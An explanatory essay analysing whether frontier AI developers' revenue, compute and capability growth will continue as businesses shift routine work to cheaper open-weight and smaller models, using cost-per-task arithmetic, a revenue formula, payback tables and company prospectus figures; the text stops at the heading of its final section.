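# Whether frontier AI will keep growing as businesses turn to cheaper models

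## What is growing, and how cheaper models could slow it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability publicly available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the best-known ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and sell access by subscription or by the amount of text processed. For several years, these models have become more capable while their developers have bought more computing power and earned more revenue. In 2026, many businesses began giving routine work to models that cost a fraction as much. If enough businesses do this, frontier developers may no longer be able to pay for the next advance.

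A cheaper model is any model a customer picks over a frontier model to save money. Many are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with the hardware can run them. The Banca d'Italia economist Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the training data and source code may stay private. Other cheaper models are small, a generation old, or specialised in one kind of work, such as legal review.

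Open-weight models are not always cheap. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026 at about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but still well above the price of several other models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed-weight model, by 80%. OpenAI's finance chief said the cut made Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

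Training is building a model, and inference is running it for users. Training has two stages, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. A developer pays for training before the first sale and for inference with every request. Both need compute, meaning chips and time on them.

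### Choosing a model

Lindy, a San Francisco startup, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. At first it relied heavily on Anthropic's best models, and the bill grew larger than its payroll for more than two dozen employees. In June 2026 its founder announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, at about a tenth of the cost. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) contrasts Lindy with Comment.io, a startup building a document editor for programmers and AI agents. Comment.io stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI because its founder did not want to spend two or three extra weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes.

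Both founders were comparing what a cheaper model saves with what its extra mistakes cost. Developers bill by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* gives list prices of $10 (reading) and $50 (writing) per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, against $1.25 and $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark. Suppose an assistant reads an email thread of 10,000 tokens and drafts a reply of 500. This costs 12.5 cents with Astra and about 1.5 cents with Muse Spark. Now suppose Muse Spark gets one more reply in twenty wrong than Astra does, and an employee on $40 an hour needs five minutes to fix each one. The repairs add almost 17 cents to the average reply, which is more than the 11 cents saved by using Muse Spark.

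So the cost per task matters more to a buyer than the price per token. It is the price per token times the number of tokens used, plus the cost of retries and checking. Models also differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3's token prices were roughly half those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Taboga calculates that a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run on it. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens on those tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models.

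Few large companies use one kind of model for everything. Those that Financial Express interviewed in India and elsewhere keep frontier models for complex reasoning and use smaller or open ones for summarising, classifying and data extraction. Software can choose the model for each request, which is known as routing. The tasks that require an expensive model also change, because last year's frontier abilities get cheap quickly while the newest stay expensive. Watkins (2026) compares this pattern to model years in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*.

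### Four things called growth

People who say that frontier AI is growing may mean any of four things.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the capability of the best models with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The group's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the top score rising 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year.

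Different measures of compute grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. For a single company, spending may be the easiest measure to follow. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on a path of quadrupling each year.

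Use is usually measured in tokens, though that is a rough gauge. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that a short response can be worth a great deal and a long one very little. AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, also inflate the count. A single agent task can use dozens of times more tokens than a chat message, according to The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026).

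OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the companies had not actually earned that much in a year. The total also mixes two accounting methods. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

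These four usually rise together, but they don't have to. In October 2026, use climbed while revenue hardly moved. Customers of Ramp, whose software American businesses use to manage spending, spent 1.65% more on AI that month while the average price per token fell 21%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). If both figures cover the same purchases, those businesses used nearly 30% more tokens for almost the same money.

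Capability can rise without a bigger pretraining run. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, relays figures from Kaplan on three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet). They were almost equally good at predicting text, which is what pretraining teaches, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The gain came from later training, which also takes compute.

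Revenue could keep rising even if capability stopped improving, because most potential customers have yet to make full use of existing AI. You and Bye expect it would keep rising for a while. Compute can also grow without revenue from models. Meta earns nothing directly from either its closed frontier model or its open one, according to the analyst Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*, yet it is building a data centre that Epoch AI expects to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028.

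Frontier developers can lose market share without selling less. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many competing models, the share of tokens going to closed models from four leading American developers fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But Taboga notes that the number of tokens going to those models rose nearly fortyfold.

### From lost customers to slower progress

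You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces better AI. Cheaper models could weaken this loop in four steps: buyers move work to cheaper models (substitution), frontier developers earn less than they planned, they raise and spend less on compute and research, and capability rises more slowly. The slowdown requires all four steps, and any of them could fail.

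Few businesses may switch to cheaper models, and those that do may stay with the same developer. In September 2026, only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used the services that give access to open-weight models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The growth in volume was coming from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own mid-priced models. A customer who switches from Claude Opus to the cheaper Claude Sonnet still pays Anthropic, though less than before.

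Even if a lot of work moves to cheaper models, new work may replace it, and the developers would still earn what they planned. But they could earn less than planned even when hardly any customers leave. Patience argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share, because a buyer who can credibly threaten to switch gets a discount and stays.

The third step, from sales to research budgets, is less certain than it seems, because investors pay for compute ahead of revenue and some frontier developers have rich parent companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, though both use much of it for other things. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute and rely on revenue, and the funding it attracts, to rent more, so a shortfall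 in sales would hit them first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on restraining AI development, models a developer's compute as split between serving customers, capability research and safety research. When customers leave, a developer that still has cash, or a contract it cannot get out of, could move the chips that served them to research and for a time do more of it.

The least certain part is how much a smaller research budget would slow progress in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so halving compute would still leave about 71% of the pace. That ratio is a modelling choice. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a harsher result in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They derive that growth in the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete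 at a given reliability, must be proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projection, models that handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the most advanced models make research ten times as fast as it was when AI could first automate coding, using the same compute. Whitfill and colleagues link better algorithms to compute spending, which rules out AI accelerating its own progress without more chips.

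If cheaper models slowed the frontier, they would also partly slow their own progress, because their developers learn from frontier models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind the American frontier, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not learn from it.

### The revenue formula

The first two steps come down to arithmetic:

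next year's frontier revenue = R × [(1 − m)(1 − p) + n]

R is frontier developers' revenue this year, and m is the share of it that moves to cheaper models. p is the price cut on the rest, and n is new spending as a share of R.

If R = 100, m = 0.4 and p = 0.2, customers move 40 of the 100 elsewhere, and a 20% price cut reduces the remaining 60 to 48. If new spending equals last year's revenue (n = 1.0), total revenue rises to 148. It stays at 100 if n = 0.52 and falls to 88 if n = 0.4.

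Neither result shows whether research suffers, because developers set their budgets against a plan. If the plan was to triple revenue, which is less growth than OpenAI and Anthropic together achieved in 2025, the developer would need n = 2.0 without substitution or price cuts. With them, it would need n = 2.52, about a quarter more. At 148, its revenue has grown by almost half but is still less than half of what it planned to spend from. The losses from m and p can never exceed the original 100, whereas n has no ceiling. Substitution slows growth while a market is multiplying, but it can determine whether revenue rises or falls once new spending tails off.

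When a customer moves to a cheaper model from the same developer, m should include only the money that developer loses. The extra use that a price cut attracts belongs in n, so n depends partly on p, and a deep cut may partly or wholly pay for itself. Published prices often combine the effects of m and p. The average price that Ramp tracks fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, but its economist told Roytburg that this reflected customers trading down as well as developers cutting prices. Using 0.41 for p and also including the trading down in m would therefore count the trading down twice.

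### Why 2026, and three answers

The question became pressing around the middle of 2026, as AI companies moved from flat subscriptions to billing by use. This raised the cost of finishing a task even as token prices fell, and some customers spent a year's AI budget in months. Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, against an average of $4 for the top models, according to a Citi note that Soni reported in June. Anthropic had just filed to go public, and *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, an Axios article, quoted a startup chief who called the risk of businesses switching "existential". By autumn, sales growth had slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

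There are three views of what comes next, each based on a different term of the formula. The first, based on n, is that frontier growth will continue because each advance opens up work that nobody could buy before. Coding agents did this in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled.

The second view is that cheaper models slow the frontier's growth. Its proponents emphasize (1 − m)(1 − p) and doubt that n will be large enough to make up the loss. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* argued in August that businesses were reaching their limit on AI spending.

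The third view starts from m and traces where the money goes. Taboga argues that open-weight models redistribute profits across the AI industry without eliminating them. Money that a customer stops paying Anthropic may go to a company that hosts open models, and from there to the makers of chips and data centres. The formula covers only frontier developers, so their revenue could fall to 88 in a year when total spending on AI rose.

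## The case that frontier growth will continue

People who expect frontier growth to continue accept that cheaper models will take a lot of routine work. They think frontier developers will earn more anyway, because the best model is worth its price on valuable work and each new one can do tasks that no earlier model could. Some also expect frontier models to speed up the research that produces their successors.

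The fullest version of the case is in Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. In an earlier draft, Anthropic bet that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Anthropic charges mainly by use, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* highlights the company's name for this, "pay-for-intelligence". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was just as confident after reports that OpenAI had missed some revenue and user targets, telling Bloomberg that the company was seeing a "vertical wall of demand", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

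Both companies profit if investors and customers believe this. Lambert (2026) has the opposite interest, since he builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates. Yet in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, he says he still pays for the best closed model and thinks people overstate how much open models have caught up.

Proponents argue that frontier revenue will keep rising, and by enough to pay for further advances. None of them promises a repeat of early 2026's growth, and Anthropic expects its own growth rate to decline over time, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

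### When the better model is worth its price

Suppose a frontier model completes a task 90% of the time and charges $5, while a cheaper one succeeds 75% of the time and charges 50 cents. Suppose also that a failure costs the buyer a quarter of what the finished task is worth. If V is the value of the task and s is the success rate, then

net value = s × V − price − (1 − s) × V/4

| Value of the task | Net value with the frontier model | Net value with the cheaper model |
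|---|---|---|
| $200 | $170 | $137 |
| $24 | $16 | $16 |
| $2 | −$3.25 | $0.88 |

On the $200 task, the buyer gains $33 by choosing the frontier model over the cheaper one. On the $2 task, the frontier model costs more than the work is worth. The buyer does equally well with either model on a $24 task, because the frontier model's extra reliability is worth the extra $4.50 it costs.

This threshold rises as the cheaper model improves. If the cheaper model reaches 85%, the frontier model is the better buy only for tasks worth more than $72. A frontier developer can lower the threshold by cutting its price. Anthropic cut Claude Opus prices by 20% in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same cut in the original example would lower the threshold from $24 to about $19.

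Frontier developers could therefore keep most of the revenue even if they lose most of the tasks. Something like this happened on Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Those customers may have been overpaying. Many buyers don't know how often models succeed at the work they need done, and Lambert warns that public benchmarks are a poor substitute. Developers can tune a model to a popular test, and an average score can hide one very weak result.

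The example allows only one attempt at each task, which favours the frontier model. If the buyer can spot a failure immediately and at no cost, it can run the cheaper model again. Allowing a second attempt raises the success rate to about 94%, provided that attempt is as likely to work as the first, and brings the average cost to 63 cents. On the $200 task this is worth $184, against $170 for one attempt with the frontier model. Retrying raises the frontier model's value to $192, but allowing a third attempt with the cheaper model raises its value to $195.

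The better model's advantage is therefore clearest where mistakes are hard to notice, or where a cheaper model fails the same way every time. Programming often fits neither description, because automated tests catch many errors. It is also the one field where Lambert expects open models to stay close behind. That is awkward for Anthropic, because, as Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* describes, its rise owes much to programmers willing to pay a lot for Claude.

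### Work that no model could do before

Frontier models need to take on new valuable tasks to keep growing, because improvements in cheaper models raise the threshold at which a frontier model is worth using. Lambert argues that the best closed models keep becoming capable of even more valuable tasks. He concedes that the savings are enormous once an open model can do a given task, but says the frontier has moved on to other tasks by then. He therefore describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

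Programming shows how quickly this can happen. In early 2025, Anthropic's models could complete tasks that took an engineer a little under an hour. By mid-2026, they could complete tasks that took more than a working day, according to Mint, which cites measurements by the research group METR. A company that wanted a day's programming done in early 2025 had to pay a person to do it. If it now pays Anthropic instead, the money is new to the AI industry. Anthropic hopes to do the same in finance, healthcare, scientific research and manufacturing.

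A figure from the prospectus seems to support this directly. According to Yeni Şafak's paraphrase, more than 80% of "last quarter's" revenue came from models less than six months old. The article appeared in the week of the October filing, so "last quarter" could mean the third quarter or the second, which was the latest with full accounts in that version of the prospectus.

Either way, the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A law firm might spend $10,000 a month on Claude to summarise contracts and switch to each new version on the day it comes out. All $10,000 would then count as revenue from a new model, though the firm would be doing the same work for the same money. A developer that replaces its models every few months, and whose customers upgrade promptly, could report 80% in a year when its sales did not grow.

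Anthropic's figures on existing customers are more useful because they rule out upgrades for the same work as the only explanation. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that the company's "net revenue retention" of about 900% means that for every $100 customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, they were spending roughly $900 by September 2026, even after allowing for those who cut back or left. If the law firm were typical, the figure would be 100%.

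Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months had grown about thirteenfold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If the two measures are comparable, about 70% of the revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier.

But a customer can spend nine times as much without buying new kinds of work. A bank that extends Claude from 100 programmers to 900 multiplies its bill by nine, and a cheaper model may soon be able to do what all 900 are using it for. There is some evidence that uses are spreading. Among customers who spent at least $100,000 over a year, more than half used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% in the last quarter of 2025. This may reflect new kinds of work, but customers can also use a new application for old work.

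### Models that help build their successors

In the loop You and Bye describe, customers' payments fund the next model. Anthropic is also counting on an internal loop, in which each model does part of the research for the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus on the blog thezvi, considers "closing the loop" Anthropic's core business plan. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

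In the full version of this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, each model builds a better one without human involvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The business argument can work with much less automation. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, up from "low single-digits" before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Writing code is only part of building a model, since people also develop theory, find training data and check that the result is safe.

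The loop could make a lead more valuable without making it longer. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a developer six months behind trails by 7 points. Suppose that models of a certain ability double the pace of research at any company that has them. The follower reaches that ability six months after the leader and speeds up in the same way, so it remains six months behind, but the gap is now 14 points. The wider gap makes the lead more valuable because customers care about what a model can do.

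This argument holds only if competitors have to wait to use the leader's models. Once a frontier developer releases a model, competitors can pay to use it for their own research, including research on cheaper models. The leader then has a head start only with the models it has not yet released.

The record so far supports this argument better for frontier developers as a group than for any single company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each failed to hold the lead for long. Claude was already writing more than four-fifths of Anthropic's code in May 2026, but Anthropic struggled against OpenAI the following quarter. Mowshowitz recalls that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

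Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the same quarter. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to this dip in model quality, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter because Opus 5.5 was once again the best model available. The slowdown is evidence for the second view if customers left for cheaper models or ran out of budget, but not if they left for a better model from OpenAI, since frontier developers as a whole would then have lost nothing. Fourth-quarter sales at both companies should help to distinguish these explanations.

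Frontier developers could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might hold back its models relative to those of less cautious competitors, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will not do most of this alone. A company that expects to lose if it fails to close the loop has an obvious reason not to slow down until its competitors do.

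### How much new spending the view needs

The value of reliability keeps m low in the revenue formula, because it gives customers a reason to keep their most valuable work on frontier models. The rest depends on n, the new spending as a share of existing revenue.

New spending has recently been large relative to existing revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. New spending must therefore have equalled at least 47% of second-quarter revenue, and more if any customers left or paid lower prices. Some of it may have moved from other frontier developers, and that part would not be new spending for frontier developers as a group.

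Growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. But the growth rate had been 145% a quarter earlier. If it fell by the same proportion again, it would be about 15% a quarter, or 75% a year.

Frontier AI companies still have a large market to grow into. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* treats this as the company's implied market. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $105 billion of annualised revenue in August 2026. Suppose that each year 40% of their revenue moves to cheaper models and prices fall by 20% on the rest. To double their revenue every year, they would need $160 billion of new revenue in the first year, $319 billion in the second and $638 billion in the third. Their combined revenue would then be $840 billion a year, or about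 2% of the $40 trillion.

That is a small share of the value but a very large bill. Customers will pay only part of what a task is worth to them, and they have to reorganise their work before they can use AI for most of it. In Noahpinion's *Anthropic’s moat is Claude*, the economist Noah Smith is encouraged by how few potential customers have adopted Anthropic's products so far. He also calculates that ordinary economic growth would make the world economy less than three times larger by 2041. Anthropic would have to keep increasing its share of what the economy produces for its stock to do as well as Facebook's has since 2012.

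New spending also has to keep growing, because customers eventually move the work that earlier advances opened up to cheaper models. Suppose each month's advances open up work for which customers pay an extra $1 billion a month, and all of it moves to cheaper models six months later. Frontier revenue from this work climbs to $6 billion a month and then stops rising, even though frontier models keep improving. For it to keep rising, later advances must open up more spending than earlier ones, cheaper models must take longer to catch up, or customers must leave some work with frontier developers after a cheaper model can do it. If they left a quarter of it, monthly revenue would keep rising by $250 million each month.

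## The case that cheaper models will slow it

In that example, frontier developers keep each month's new work for six months before it moves to cheaper models. If they kept it for only three, revenue from it would level off at $3 billion a month instead of $6 billion. People who think cheaper models will slow the frontier expect this period to be short. In their view, much business work needs only a certain level of ability, and once a cheap model reaches that level, few customers will pay for more. Developers would then have only a few months to earn back the cost of each frontier model.

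### Who says cheaper models are enough

Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, a startup that makes kitchen bins for food waste, told Axios that switching was an "existential" and "escalating" risk, and that some open models were "as good without the price tag". Rogers speaks as a customer, and so in a way does Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist whose interest is in the companies that buy AI. Gurley told Newcomer (2026) that nobody wants to depend on a single supplier of tokens, least of all an expensive one. "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen," he added, meaning anyone except the companies that build and sell the models.

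Microsoft uses OpenAI's models and now offers cheaper ones of its own. According to Business Today (2026), its chief executive, Satya Nadella, thinks AI should become a commodity, with businesses choosing between models on cost and performance. In a post that ITPro quotes, he wrote that this means "using the right model for each task".

Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* describes a cybersecurity system called MDASH. Microsoft designed a small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to handle up to 90% of the system's tasks, leaving the hardest 10% to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. MDASH beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on the CyberGym benchmark, at half the cost. But The Decoder points out that the score is for the whole system, including GPT-5.4. The small model might do much worse alone.

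Nikesh Arora, who runs the cybersecurity software company Palo Alto Networks, told CNBC that token prices need to fall by up to 90% before large companies adopt AI at scale, according to The Next Web's *Palo Alto’s CEO says AI prices must fall 90%*. Soni reports that he also urged AI developers to charge today what they expect tokens to cost in a few years, which he calls "forward pricing". As a customer, Arora has a financial interest in arguing for lower prices.

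Brian Armstrong runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which buys a lot of AI for its programmers. He predicted on X that within 12 to 18 months, about 80% of AI workloads could shift to models that are 99% cheaper. He compares this to gaming PCs, where most people don't buy the most powerful one. He expects the best models to keep the other 20% of workloads, including scientific research and advanced agents.

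Neither Arora nor Armstrong predicts that the frontier will stall. Arora calls demand for AI "infinite" and Armstrong calls it "near infinite". Whether Armstrong's forecast would hurt frontier developers depends on how much of their revenue comes from the hardest 20% of workloads, which they would keep. If every workload costs the same today, they would lose 80% of their revenue, and revenue from the remaining work would have to grow fivefold to replace it. If the hardest 20% already accounts for half of the spending, revenue from that work would only have to double.

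### When extra ability is worth little

Suppose a company uses a model to read 100,000 invoices a month, and each mistake costs $2 to fix. A cheaper model that reads 99% of them correctly makes 1,000 mistakes, which cost $2,000 to fix. Even a perfect model could save the company at most that $2,000, or 2 cents an invoice. So however capable frontier models become, their developers will lose this work if they charge over 2 cents an invoice more than the cheaper model. If the cheaper model improves to 99.5%, that limit falls to 1 cent.

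Reading invoices doesn't get harder each year, but the price of having AI do it keeps falling. The research firm Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. At that rate, the price halves in just under four and a half months. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of Qwen 3.5-35B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and cost 10 cents per million tokens read, against $3 for Sonnet.

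Savings are sometimes smaller. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared list prices in July and found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was roughly 90% cheaper. In June he wrote that open models were already good enough for most uses. Alderson, who writes about the cost of running AI, wonders whether frontier developers can keep charging a premium "for being slightly better".

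How much "slightly" matters depends on what mistakes cost. Val Bercovici of WEKA, which helps companies run AI models more cheaply, told Soni that open models are "90% as good at 10% of the price". A model 90% as good as a perfect one would make 10,000 mistakes a month on the invoices. Fixing them would cost $20,000, or 20 cents an invoice, which could easily exceed the saving. A model that is 90% as good is probably fine for brainstorming product names.

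Some buyers have gone back to older models, showing that they don't need the newest ones. In June, executives told the Financial Times that their companies were trying to control costs with usage caps, open models and tips such as switching to older, cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026). An older model from the same developer competes with the new one that the developer has just paid to build.

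The argument is weaker for work that involves an opponent. A bank's fraud filter may be good enough this year and fail next year, because fraudsters can buy better models too. The same is true of defending a computer network, which is Arora's business, and of litigation when the other side has a better model. In these fields the ability required rises as frontier models improve, so a cheaper model that reaches today's level may not be good enough by the time customers use it.

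### How long a model has to pay for itself

How long a frontier model stays ahead of cheaper models can matter more than its total lifetime earnings. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop. After running costs, it earns the developer $2 billion a month while it is ahead and $500 million a month once a cheaper model matches it. These figures are invented and assume that customers leave as soon as the cheaper model catches up.

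| Time ahead of cheaper models | Earned while ahead | Left to recover | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $10 billion | nothing | 5 |
| 4 months | $8 billion | $2 billion | 8 |
| 2 months | $4 billion | $6 billion | 14 |

The capability lag is the time a cheaper model takes to catch up. If it is under five months, each month lost from the lead adds three months to the payback, because the developer earns $1.5 billion less in that month and has to make it up at $500 million a month. Small differences between estimates of the lag therefore change the payback time considerably. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months for open models, which would mean breaking even after eight months. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months for Chinese models would let the developer recover everything before it was matched.

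A developer may not have 14 months, or even eight, before it needs to release another model. In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

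If the successor arrives after six months and takes over the old model's remaining customers, an old model that had a four-month lead will have earned $9 billion, slightly less than it cost. With a two-month lead, it will have earned only $6 billion.

Anthropic's older models seem to lose revenue this quickly. They brought in less than a fifth of the company's revenue in one quarter, though many customers may have upgraded to newer models.

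The payback period gets longer if the successor costs more. If the next model costs $15 billion and earns no more than the first did, a developer with a four-month lead takes 18 months to break even instead of eight. To break even in eight months, the developer would have to earn 50% more, or $3 billion a month while ahead and $750 million a month afterwards. Frontier developers therefore need new customers or more valuable work just to keep the payback period the same as costs rise.

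A new model doesn't have to cost more than the one before it. Kaplan's figures for three Claude Sonnet models show that capability can rise with hardly any improvement in pretraining, although TechCentral.ie reports that each new Claude has to be bigger than the last. Anthropic's total costs did grow faster than its sales between the second and third quarters of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue rose 47% over the same period, so operating costs must have risen about 66%. Those costs include serving customers as well as building models, and a company growing this fast may choose to increase its spending before its sales catch up.

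The example also overstates the cost that the old model's sales have to cover. Some of the $10 billion pays for research methods, data and software that the developer uses again in the successor. If $3 billion of it carries over, the developer has to recover only $7 billion from the old model, which takes three and a half months of a four-month lead.

A model that loses money slows progress only if its developer responds by building less or waiting longer. Waiting is risky, because another frontier developer may release a better model in the meantime. Investors can also cover the losses, as they have so far. The argument for a slowdown is that investors will stop if one model after another fails to earn back its cost.

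### Anthropic's own warning

Anthropic warned in the prospectus it filed in October that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", TechCentral.ie reports. It also disclosed that "substantially all" of its revenue came from its AI tools. Unlike Google and Meta, it could not fall back on advertising if its models became hard to tell apart from cheaper ones.

In a prospectus, companies list many risks they don't expect to happen, so the warning is poor evidence that differences between models will narrow. The warning also covers more than cheaper models, since "advanced AI models" include those of OpenAI and Google.

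Competition between frontier developers can also lower prices. In July, SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on coding benchmarks at less than half the price, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price. In the revenue formula, p, the price cut on the work that frontier developers keep, can rise as the differences between models narrow, even if m stays at zero.

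Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and can cut back or stop buying, according to a warning in its draft prospectus reported in Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Revenue could therefore fall suddenly, though customers who are free to leave often stay.

### Why customers may stay, and how routing changes that

The main objection to the payback argument is that businesses take much longer to switch than cheaper models take to catch up on benchmarks. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, estimates that benchmark leads halve every six to twelve months, but finds no similar decline in switching costs. Customers have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software and into their regulatory compliance procedures, so switching involves more than replacing the model.

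Tests can also make a cheaper model look ready before it is. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* that many businesses want to switch to open models, but that these models are not yet good enough at tasks unlike those they were trained on. Some large companies also have security concerns about Chinese models.

The developer benefits a great deal if customers are slow to leave. In the payback example, suppose a cheaper model catches up after two months but customers take another three to switch. The developer earns the full $2 billion a month until they leave, and breaks even after five months instead of 14. It may have to give discounts to keep those customers, as Patience argues. If they all stay but discounts cut its earnings to $1.2 billion a month after the second month, it breaks even after seven months, still half the original time.

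Surveys may exaggerate how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers. In a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. But a planned move is much easier to handle than an overnight shutdown, and some companies have prepared even for a shutdown. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone to comply with an order to block foreign nationals. Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra, quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, said that teams that had planned for losing a supplier "barely noticed".

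A company that can switch suppliers in an emergency can also switch to save money. Routing, which sends different requests to different models, makes this easier because the company can move one kind of request at a time. Coinbase's software picks a model for each request based on the task, the price and whether it can reuse text that a model has already processed, according to The Decoder. West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* (2026) cites a report from The Information that Coinbase had cut its AI spending "nearly in half" by late June while using more tokens, in part by making Chinese open-weight models the default. Coinbase was already experimenting with GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had just released.

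Coinbase is a technology company with an unusually keen chief executive, and some of its savings came from reusing text. Most businesses will take longer to set up routing, but they only have to do the hardest part once. After that, trying a new model may take little more than adding it to a list and checking its output.

Routing software that sends invoices to a cheap model can also send the hardest requests to the latest Claude on the day it comes out. A frontier developer would then earn more in the first month but lose routine work earlier, so recovering the model's cost would depend even more on how many requests remain too hard for other models.

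## The case that cheaper models shift revenue without slowing AI

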